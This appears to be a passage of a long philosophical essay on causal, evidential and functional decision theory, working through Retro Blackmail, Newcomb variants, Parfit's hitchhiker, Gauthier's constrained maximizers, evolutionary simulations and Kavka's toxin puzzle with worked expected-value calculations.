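In *Can You Control the Past*, Joe Carlsmith takes the refusal at time 3 to show that CDT is wrong. In his version, two identical deterministic programs receive identical inputs, and each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. For a CDT agent that is 99% sure its twin will defect, the expected value of cooperating is $10,000 and that of defecting is $11,000. But the twins must make the same choice, so an agent that cooperates will get $1,000,000 and one that defects will get $1,000. Carlsmith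 thinks this argument for cooperating is as good after the copying as before it. Causalists reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that one twin's choice has no effect on the other's. Both sides agree about what a CDT agent will do, which is enough to cause problems for the agent.

### Retro Blackmail

In Soares and Fallenstein's main example, a program has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher can perfectly predict the behavior of any program whose code he has. He has written a virus that, if released, will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program sends him $100 million within a day. He dislikes risk, and will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

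Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. But he would lose $150 million himself if the program refused. If it would pay with probability r, his expected gain in millions is 100r − 150(1 − r), so even a risk-neutral researcher would need r to exceed 60%. Code that made the program refuse half the time would therefore deter him.

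If the program can commit to refusing blackmail before the researcher obtains its code, and he will then study the new version, the commitment is worth up to $100 million under CDT. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the original code. The program can still modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus, but he must predict from the original code whether it will do so.

The program reasons about the version of itself that the researcher is studying:

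- If that version would bind itself to refuse, the researcher will not release the virus. The program then loses nothing, whether or not it modifies itself.
- If that version would not bind itself, he will release the virus. The program then loses $150 million if it has modified itself and $100 million if it hasn't.
- Modifying itself now has no effect on what that version would do.

The program would therefore gain nothing by modifying itself in the first case and would lose $50 million in the second, so it declines. The researcher follows the same reasoning in the old code, sees that the program won't modify itself, releases the virus and collects his money.

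The program might even pay to stop someone else from installing the modification. If z is the probability the program assigns to the version under study binding itself, the modification would cost it an expected $50 million × (1 − z). Soares and Fallenstein note in a footnote that z could consistently be zero, and that the program would then pay $49 million to avoid the modification. After paying the researcher too, it would have lost $149 million, while a program that had been certain to refuse from the start would have lost nothing.

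The left side of the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k is zero here, because the commitment doesn't change the chance of blackmail. The cost k of keeping the commitment can be as high as $50 million. We can't use the Binding Principle to excuse this loss, since the program could bind itself and declines to.

The age of the code matters more than when the researcher obtained it. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the program would decline the modification even before he had access to the original code, as long as he was going to read the original. Rewriting the running program does not change an archived copy.

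If the program could show the researcher its new code before he decided, and he would look at it, the modification would be a cause of his decision, and CDT would again value it at up to $100 million. The programmers had an easier remedy, which was to build in the refusal from the start. CDT recommends this to anyone building an agent that might face this blackmailer, because the builder's choice still affects the original code. A finished program that follows CDT would not add the refusal if it were missing.

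### Predictions older than the agent

People don't have archived source code, but someone could in principle predict them from facts that were settled very early. In the extreme case, Meacham's predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. At any point in the agent's life after such a prediction, CDT recommends taking both boxes and recommends against committing to take only one.

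Carlsmith describes a version of Newcomb's problem that he credits to Amanda Askell. Your great-grandfather, whose predictions were right about 80% of the time, left two boxes in the attic for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. EDT values taking only the opaque box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, and would not have paid a cent at any time in the preceding eighteen years to become someone who leaves the $1,000 behind. Carlsmith, who favours one-boxing, says this version strengthens his intuition for two-boxing.

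Retro Blackmail has the same structure but is harder to dismiss, because its predictor is looking for victims. A causalist can say that the program makes the best of a bad situation by paying, and that its original code, which it had no control over, is to blame. This defends the payment but doesn't protect the program from the next person who obtains the original code.

### The successor that a CDT agent would build

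If a CDT agent could rewrite itself completely, or write a program to replace itself, it would build something that no longer follows CDT. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that modifies itself at time t would want all its later choices to be the ones that look best given everything it could still influence at t.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* takes its title from the common nickname for this successor. Suppose the agent writes the successor on Monday. If Omega, the usual name for the predictor, examines the successor on Tuesday and then fills the boxes, the successor takes only the opaque box. If Omega instead examined the original agent on Sunday and inferred what the successor would be like, the successor takes both boxes. Any program the successor writes on Friday will also treat Monday as the cutoff.

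Omega might rely on both examinations. The successor's choice should then depend on how much the later one adds. Given the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, it should take one box only if its disposition to do so, as Omega saw it on Tuesday, raised the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Son of CDT would do well in every problem of this sort that began after its creation, but it would still pay a blackmailer who had studied its parent's code. A comment on Carlsmith's essay concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to repair itself, since whatever it becomes will still ignore correlations that predate the change.

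Some people doubt that a CDT agent would build this successor. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can build either Son of CDT or a program that acts on all correlations, old and new. The second program will usually find Omega's box full, so it will have more money for making paperclips. Since CDT favours whatever causes the most paperclips, it might seem that the agent should build the second program.

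This objection fails unless building the second program would change what Omega does. If Omega filled the boxes based on Sunday's examination, their contents are the same whichever successor the agent builds, and the second program would leave $1,000 behind for nothing. The agent would prefer to build the second program only if Omega was going to conduct another examination.

A better reason to doubt the description is that it assumes others will respond only to what the successor does. If the agent expected someone to reward programs that always pick the alphabetically first option, and the reward was large enough, it would build such a program. What a CDT agent builds depends on its beliefs about the world its successor will face, and it builds Son of CDT when it believes nobody will reward or punish the successor for how it decides, apart from what it does.

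### Theories that need no early start

One response to Retro Blackmail is to replace CDT with a theory whose advice doesn't depend on when the correlations arose. Soares and Fallenstein recommend this, giving as an example updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. They trace that theory to two ideas, and Retro Blackmail shows why it needs both.

The first idea is to choose a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and to ignore what the agent has actually observed when choosing it. In the ordinary version of the blackmail, the policy of paying when the virus appears leads to a loss of $100 million, while the policy of refusing leads to no virus and no loss. An agent that selects policies therefore refuses, even after it sees that the virus is out, just as it would have bound itself to do.

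Selecting policies is not enough when the researcher has the original code. If the agent still uses causal reasoning to compare policies, it assumes its choice cannot affect the version he is studying, and it pays as before. The second idea deals with this by having the agent ask what would happen if its algorithm gave a certain answer wherever anyone ran it or reasoned about it. If the algorithm's answer is to bind itself, the version under study binds itself too, the researcher foresees this, and nobody releases a virus.

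Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, rests on the same idea about algorithms. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he explains why he finds the theory unconvincing. Suppose a blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. You will never be blackmailed again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

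He also has a more technical worry. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would happen if the output were different supposes something mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that the theory recommended two-boxing would imply both that the box would be empty and that it would be full. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls them the most problematic element of functional decision theory and tries to do without them. Its agents are uncertain about their own policies and treat their actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, which makes the framework a form of EDT.

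Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants. Someone with enough pride prefers being ruined to giving in, so refusing has the best consequences for them, and blackmailers who know this stay away. With the figures in Retro Blackmail, a program that minded giving in as much as losing a further $50 million would have no reason to pay. Such a program can follow CDT exactly, but the pride must have been in its original code. According to CDT, adding pride after the researcher has his copy would be as useless as adding a policy of refusing.

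### Binding oneself now

If late commitments are useless, perhaps an agent should commit as early as it can to how it will act in every kind of case it might face. Schwarz attributes one such proposal to Spohn, which is to commit in advance to one-boxing.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, offers another reading of Spohn's paper, which argues that causal decision theorists should one-box. He takes Spohn to hold that even someone who had never heard of the problem had already made the decision before the prediction, because thinking about the problem only reveals a view they already held. On that reading, nobody needs a commitment device, since their existing attitude caused the prediction. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different one. This seems right for anyone who really is undecided. The objection is weaker if the predictor can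 tell how the reconsideration will end, although even then the later choice does not cause the prediction.

In *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, Schmied tries to keep the practical advice of functional decision theory without its claims about rational choice. He imagines making one "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. He separates decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from commitment theory, the study of how to force your future self to be irrational when that would benefit you.

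Schmied acknowledges that keeping the commitment can mean burning to death. In a case he adapts from William MacAskill, you can take a box on the left or a box on the right. The right box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if he predicted that you would take the right one on seeing a bomb, and has otherwise left it empty. You look and see a bomb. Anyone who had committed to the left box would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning, with a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death. Someone who thought that risk worth taking in advance has to take the left box even after seeing the bomb. The predictor is dead and you will never meet another, so the only good in taking it is that you keep your commitment.

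A reader of Schmied's essay objects that a commitment made today would bind people only with respect to what they learn later, because going further would look like a mistake under the theory they now follow. For a causal decision theorist, the great commitment would then be Son of CDT. Schmied replies to much the same worry in a footnote. He says that hardly anyone was studied by a predictor, before making the commitment, closely enough for it to tell whether they would make his commitment or adopt functional decision theory outright. That is plausible for people, but it doesn't help a program whose original code someone else has, and such programs were the original reason for worrying about early correlations.

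In a comment on the same essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that CDT correctly identifies the rational act, while functional decision theory correctly identifies the rational algorithm for an agent to have. He compares this to the conflict between judging each act by its results and judging rules by theirs. If he is right, a causal decision theorist can want to have a different algorithm without having any reason to follow it now.

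Schmied says it is tautologically good to commit oneself to whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to. But this doesn't establish which commitments are good. In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's demon leaves committed one-boxers $1,000,000 poorer than people who would two-box in the original Newcomb problem. A one-boxer can't avoid this loss by also resolving to take both boxes from the demon, because everyone already does that and the demon considers only what they would do in the original problem.

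Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon is more far-fetched or less fair than the original predictor. The two favour people with opposite dispositions. Defenders of functional decision theory can say that the demon is unfair because he rewards behaviour in a problem the agent isn't facing. But a causalist can make a similar complaint about the original predictor, who rewards agents for something other than the choice they make in front of the boxes.

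The more practical reply is that such demons are much rarer than people who reward trustworthiness. Another reader of Schwarz's post doubts that everyday trust supports functional decision theory, because people also behave well out of concern for integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the point about frequency.

Rarity affects how much one should pay to commit, as well as which way one should commit. Suppose a causal decision theorist thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a 99% accurate Newcomb predictor who will study them after today. Binding themselves now to take one box is worth $979,000 divided by a million, or about 98 cents. If demons are a tenth as common as predictors, that falls to about 88 cents. A commitment that covered ordinary dealings with people who judge character would be worth far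 more, almost entirely because of those dealings.

### An agent that may be the simulation

All of this assumes that the agent knows it is not the predictor's simulation. Scott Aaronson questions that assumption in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He argues that people could base their choice between one box and two on anything they liked, such as the number of letters in a childhood friend's name, so a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to amount to another copy of the person. Someone deliberating about the boxes might then be that copy, whose decision causally affects what is in the box.

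Cooper and colleagues put numbers on the argument. If the agent is in the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If the agent is outside it, one-boxing loses $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, one-boxing is worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing, so CDT recommends it. Much less credence would do. If s is the agent's credence that it is in the simulation, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), which holds when s is above about 0.1%.

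Retro Blackmail requires further assumptions. Suppose that the researcher simulates the program by running the old code, and that the program expects to leave itself unmodified. If the program is the simulation, binding itself would stop the researcher from releasing the virus and save the real program $100 million. If it is the real program, binding itself would cost $50 million. Where s is its credence that it is the simulation, it should bind itself if 100s > 50(1 − s), that is, if s exceeds one third. A credence of one half is therefore enough, and the program then acts as if it had made the commitment before anyone took its code.

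The argument can still work with a less accurate predictor. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulation's choice, so she is right 75% of the time. The probability that the agent should assign to being the simulation is controversial. One approach is to divide probability equally between heads and tails, and then equally between the copies that exist in each case, which gives one quarter. The other, known as thirding, is to compare the expected number of copies in each position, which gives one third. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff either way, by $249,250 or by about $332,667.

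For this to work in general, the simulation must care about what the real agent receives, as Aaronson assumes when he says the two share common interests. A copy that wanted money for itself would have no reason to fill a box that somebody else will open. The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If the researcher's simulation left out something the real program can see, the program would know it was the real one and would decline to bind itself.

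The predictor's response must also depend on the agent's policy in a suitable way. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor who simulates the agent three times and follows the majority fills the box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Cooper and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of simulations exists exactly when the response can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. A series of such models can approximate any continuous response. When the response jumps, as it does if the predictor fills the box only when she is at least 90% sure, there may be no reasonable way to assign credences that makes CDT agree with the best policy.

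Even where the method works, it guarantees only that the best policy is among those that a CDT agent could settle on. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who simulates her three times on each occasion, so by thirding she is one of the six simulations with probability 6/7. There are then three policies that she would have no wish to depart from if she expected to follow them:

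| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

The last of these is her best available policy, and the middle one is the worst. She can't tell which policy to expect of herself just by thinking that she may be a simulation, but a binding commitment made early enough would let her pick the best.

Finally, the predictor might not run a simulation. Carlsmith denies that uncertainty about who one is can save CDT. Neal thinks it can, but only against nearly perfect predictors, which he argues would have to simulate a person's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that they were simulated, and CDT would recommend one box. No existing technology can do this. Predictors built today would use statistical patterns in people's histories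 and examination results, and Neal argues that they could still be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Someone facing such a predictor is certainly the real participant, so CDT recommends both boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even without a simulation, on the grounds that anything sure to match its behaviour is relevantly like a copy of it. That is much harder to believe of a statistical forecast or a reading of someone's DNA than of a program running the agent's own code.

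## A stranded traveller's promise to pay for a rescue

An agent who meets a predictor in time to influence her can still fail because she doesn't believe him. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the standard case. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He can't pay her now, but he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. Whenever he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell that he is lying, so he spends the night in the desert.

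Later writers gave the traveller more to lose and called the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the traveller is dying, and the driver, who detects lies with 99% accuracy, wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. A self-interested CDT agent refuses to pay once it arrives, because the ride is over and paying has no further good effects. EDT also recommends refusing, since for someone who already knows he is in town, paying is only evidence that he will be $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent who cared enough about honesty, or about the driver, would pay.

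Parfit considers the objection that the man could decide to keep his promise, since deciding would get him home. He replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. If the man can decide this, he must expect to act against his own interests later, so he is no longer someone who is never self-denying.

### How much belief is enough

Suppose the driver cares only about money and the detour costs her 20. The traveller promises her 100, and being rescued is worth 1,000 to him. If she thinks he will pay with probability p, she expects to gain 100p − 20 by giving him a ride, so she helps if p, the credibility of his promise, is at least 0.2. Promising 200 would halve that threshold, but in Parfit's case the credibility is zero, so a larger reward wouldn't help.

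An unreliable commitment can be enough to get the traveller rescued. Suppose he can send his bank an irrevocable order to pay the driver 100 when he reaches town, but such orders go through only one time in four, and he will keep the money if this one fails. If the driver sees him send it and knows how often these orders work, she expects to receive 25 on average and takes him home. He ends up with 1,000 − 25 = 975 on average. An order that was certain to go through would also get him home, but would leave him with 900.

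The best order is therefore one that works 20% of the time. It raises the chance of rescue from zero to one, so q₁ − q₀ is 1 in the inequality (q₁ − q₀) · V > c + k. V is 1,000 and the expected cost k of keeping the commitment is 20, so the traveller should pay up to 980 for the order. He should pay nothing to make it more reliable, because each further percentage point costs him 1 on average and doesn't change what the driver does.

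If the order is certain to go through but he can't show it to her, its credibility is still zero and she drives off. If one driver in ten rescues strangers for nothing, an unseen order also costs him 10 on average, because he pays for a ride he would have had for free.

All this assumes that he knows the threshold. Suppose instead that the detour's cost to the driver is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 60. Each extra percentage point of credibility, up to 60%, then raises the traveller's chance of rescue by about 1.7 points. That increase is worth almost 17 to him and adds at most 2 to his expected payment, so he should raise his credibility to 60% unless the channel itself is expensive.

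### A driver who reads faces

Without a bank order, the driver has to judge whether the traveller will pay. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers a driver who is right only 70% of the time about whether a promise is honest. Being left behind costs the traveller $1,000,000, and the promised payment is $1,000. A traveller who wouldn't pay can expect to lose 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. One who would pay can expect to lose 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,700. So a CDT agent who could make himself trustworthy before meeting this driver should be willing to pay up to $399,300 to do it.

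Topper's driver always acts on her impression, but a driver with a cheap detour may have reason to ignore it. Return to the detour that costs 20 and the payment of 100, and let s be the proportion of travellers who keep their promises. If a promise strikes the driver as honest, the probability that the traveller will pay is

0.7s / (0.7s + 0.3(1 − s))

which reaches 0.2 when s is about 10%. If the promise strikes her as dishonest, the 0.7 and the 0.3 change places, and the probability reaches 0.2 when s is about 37%. When fewer than 10% of travellers pay, she should therefore leave them all behind, including the ones who look honest. When more than 37% pay, she should pick up even those who look like liars. Only between these figures does a traveller's own character affect whether he gets home, so only there does CDT give him a reason to pay for a better one.

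### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) bases a theory of morality on people's dispositions. Someone whose disposition is to seek the most utility for himself in every choice is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer is instead prepared to pass up some gains for the sake of a fair outcome that benefits everyone. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they take to be like themselves. They sometimes make mistakes because people are translucent, meaning that others can see their dispositions only imperfectly.

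Suppose people meet in random pairs. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets m, and if neither does, each gets n, where 0 < n < m < 1. Three probabilities determine which disposition does better:

- r is the probability that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
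- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him and is exploited.

In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and both people get n. A constrained maximizer gains m − n whenever he cooperates successfully and loses n whenever someone exploits him, so his expected utility is

n + rp(m − n) − (1 − r)qn

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − n whenever he exploits someone, so his expected utility is

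n + rq(1 − n)

The first is larger than the second when rp(m − n) > rq(1 − n) + (1 − r)qn. Dividing both sides by rq(m − n) gives

p/q > (1 − n)/(m − n) + (1 − r)n / (r(m − n))

The left side is the ratio of how often constrained maximizers recognise each other to how often they are exploited. The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating, which is always greater than 1. The second term depends on how common constrained maximizers are. It is zero if everyone is a constrained maximizer, and grows without limit as they become rarer.

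For example, if n is 1/3 and m is 2/3, the condition becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r, so in an evenly divided population constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are exploited. If they cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, p/q is 10/3. In an evenly divided population, they average about 0.411, compared with 0.400 for straightforward maximizers. But with the same p and q, they do worse than straightforward maximizers if they make up less than about 43% of the population. At 10%, they average about 0.296, and straightforward maximizers about 0.347.

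Franssen argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single rational actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. Suppose instead that two people each choose a disposition before they meet. On the figures above, if the other will be constrained, being constrained is worth 0.556 and being straightforward 0.467. If the other will be straightforward, being constrained is worth 0.267 and being straightforward 0.333. Each does best by matching the other, so two rational people could both end up constrained or both straightforward. A causal decision theorist therefore needs some idea of what the other person will become before deciding whether to change.

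### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because doing so brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has it. A causal decision theorist can accept the first step whenever acquiring the disposition maximises expected utility, since acquiring it is an act with effects. The second step implies that it would be rational for the traveller to pay the driver after reaching town, which CDT denies.

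Gauthier defends the second step by changing the standard for rational choice. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes his proposal that a disposition for making choices is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as those he would make with any other disposition. An act is then rational if it comes from a rational disposition, even when the agent knows a different act would be better for him.

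Parfit argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man gives up the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to prove he means it. Remembering something he read in Schelling, the man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should go ahead and kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away. Parfit thinks any plausible theory will count taking the drug as rational and what the man does under its influence as irrational.

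Such cases can arise without a robber or a predictor. Parfit's Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes happiness is all that matters for her own good, so she considers this overwork irrational. But if she cared less about the books, she would find her work boring and be even less happy. Parfit concludes that she has reason to keep a desire that sometimes makes her act irrationally.

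Gauthier replied that the drugged man's behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. But in Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the man achieves nothing when he then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It is very hard to accept that burning them is rational, but Gauthier's standard implies that it is, because the act results from a disposition that is useful to have.

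Parfit also asks when a disposition has to be useful for Gauthier's standard to apply. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier originally accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better, which would allow the threatened man to hand over the coconut.

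This revision doesn't help if the disposition once saved the man's life. Acquiring it made his life go better, so by Gauthier's revised standard he should still refuse the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be useful at the time of the act, but then he could no longer defend keeping some of the promises he wanted to defend. For example, being trustworthy is useful to the traveller while he is in the desert, but once he is in town it only costs him money, unless he is about to need someone's trust again.

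Gauthier also replies that if a policy is rational, the actions necessary to it can't be irrational. Parfit answers that the policy's success depends on the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. The traveller gets home because he is someone who will pay, and the payment comes too late to contribute. Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument similar to Gauthier's, that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to predictably act as though one had. A causalist can give them Parfit's answer too.

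Parfit seems right about the act, but Greene helps explain why the other view attracts people. He compares decision theorists to scientists who vary one thing and observe what happens. If they vary the act and keep everything else fixed, travellers who refuse to pay end up richer by the amount of the reward. If they vary the decision theory that travellers follow, those whose theory recommends paying are the ones who get home. Both findings are correct, and they conflict only if the best theory to have must also pick out the best act at every moment, which Parfit denies.

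Parfit denies that this makes the self-interest theory fail by its own standards. The theory implies that someone who would be better off trustworthy should become trustworthy if he can. He compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate, and who is not at fault if the patient refuses and dies. But changing may be hard. If someone can't do what he believes to be irrational, he must first come to believe that keeping costly promises is rational, and he can't adopt that belief just because it would benefit him. Parfit suggests that he might need hypnotists, who would also have to make him forget why he hired them.

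### Evolutionary simulations and costless commitment

Functional decision theory is meant to make such treatment unnecessary. Its followers treat the driver's prediction as depending on their choice, so they pay her without having bound themselves beforehand. Topper calls this "costless commitment". He argues that an agent like this, facing an accurate predictor, makes exactly the choices it would have wanted to precommit to, without paying for a commitment device or needing an opportunity to use one.

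He tests the theory in simulated populations where successful agents multiply. In the first simulation, 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 7, mutual defection pays 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate. Another third always defect, as CDT recommends in a single round, and the rest follow functional decision theory. Before each round, every player receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperate only if the signal indicates that the other player is one of them.

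Each generation plays 100 rounds with random partners. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, removes 1%, favouring low scorers, and gives 0.1% a new type at random. In the first generation, functional agents expect an average of 6.8 per round, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Topper reports that functional agents tend to take over. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, they always defect and do no better than CDT agents, but they start to win at around 65%.

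Topper's functional agents can also take over when CDT agents start as the large majority, which Gauthier's constrained maximizers could not do in the earlier example. The functional agents defect until they are common enough for cooperation to benefit them. While both types defect, they get the same payoffs, so the functional agents become more common only through random changes of type, which push the population towards equal shares. When Topper turned these changes off, the ratio of CDT agents to functional agents stayed at about nine to one.

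The second simulation uses Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Topper treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker case. One box always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expects that the agent would leave the 1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. Functional agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100. Functional agents take over even if there are none at the start. Topper then chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, keeping accuracy above 50%. Functional agents quickly came to dominate in three of six runs, and the least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time.

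In a third game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settles at about 78% functional agents and 22% CDT agents. Topper concedes that his CDT agents are rather shallow here, because he doesn't let them model one another.

These results show that agents benefit from being predictably cooperative when others can detect it, but they don't show that cooperating is the rational act. Parfit agrees that a transparent person does better by being trustworthy. The simulations also leave out the disposition he considers best, which is to look trustworthy without being so. An agent that reliably gave off the functional signal but always defected would have exploited the functional agents in the first simulation.

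Topper also gives his CDT agents no way to bind themselves, although he says that a CDT agent in the desert would commit itself visibly if it could. With a cheap enough device, it would do about as well as a functional agent. In the example with the detour, a traveller who always pays loses 100. A CDT agent whose visible order works 20% of the time loses an average of 20 plus the price of the order, so it does better if the order costs less than 80. A functional agent could match this by paying at random one time in five, if the driver could see that probability.

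"Costless" therefore refers only to the price of the device. Functional agents still have to pay what they promise, and the driver still has to recognise that they will. Topper accepts that this kind of commitment works only as well as the other party can predict the agent's behaviour. If the driver can't read faces at all, she will treat an honest traveller the same as a liar, whichever decision theory he follows.

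## The toxin puzzle and deterrent threats: whether intending is enough

A causal decision theorist stranded in the desert with no bank order to sign might hope to commit just by deciding to pay. Andreou explains that this seems unpromising because committing to an option seems redundant if the agent will prefer it anyway, and sticking to it seems irrational if the agent won't. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised two cases in which an agent would benefit greatly from intending to do something that it will later have no reason to do.

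### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink anything to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

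Kavka argues that you will probably fail to get the money. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument. By tomorrow afternoon, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that. You will therefore have no good reason to drink, and the pain will give you a good reason not to. You know all this tonight. But nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. So you can't form the intention, and you don't get the money.

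The argument depends on Kavka's view that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. On this view, you can't intend whatever you like, just as you can't believe whatever you like. If intentions were instead commands to yourself, you could issue one at midnight. Planning to intend now and change your mind later doesn't solve the problem, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

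Suppose the day of illness is as bad for a CDT agent as losing $10,000. Whether or not the agent has received the million, drinking the toxin tomorrow afternoon will leave it $10,000 worse off than pouring the toxin away. The agent knows that it follows CDT, so it expects to pour the toxin away. An agent that understood itself less well might wrongly expect to drink, form the intention, collect the million and then pour the toxin away.

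A contract would solve the problem by changing the agent's reasons. Kavka suggests a legal agreement to give everything the agent owns to its least favourite political party if it doesn't drink. Any enforceable forfeit of more than $10,000 would be enough for the CDT agent, because drinking would then be the better choice tomorrow afternoon, and the agent could intend it tonight. Such a contract would be worth up to $990,000, the million minus the cost of the illness. But the billionaire's terms rule out contracts, side bets and hypnotists, so the agent has to form the intention without them.

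Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that Newcomb's problem resembles the toxin puzzle, because both show that you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. This raises a problem for his earlier advice to commit to one-boxing before the predictor has her information. A CDT agent without a commitment device expects to take both boxes later, so it can't sincerely intend to take one, however much it would gain from intending to.

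Kavka's case most closely resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. You will know whether you have the million before you choose whether to drink, so drinking gives you no further evidence about it. You should therefore pour the toxin away according to EDT as well as CDT.

### Resolute agents

David Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers keep promises even when breaking them would be better for them, thinks you can win the million because it would be rational to drink the toxin. Edward McClennen defended a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute agent follows a plan because it has adopted that plan. Levy notes that McClennen regards the conflict between tonight's choice and tomorrow's as a coordination problem within one person.

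Both views need some principle by which the rationality of an intention makes the intended act rational. Levy's version is that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, and exactly those circumstances arise, it is rational to do it. This reverses the usual explanation, in which an intention is rational because the intended act is.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) supports this by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000 to the agent in the example, and doing neither is worth nothing. Intending to drink and then pouring the toxin away would be worth $1 million, but nobody can choose that as a plan, because choosing it would mean not intending to drink. Drinking is therefore part of the best course the agent can choose.

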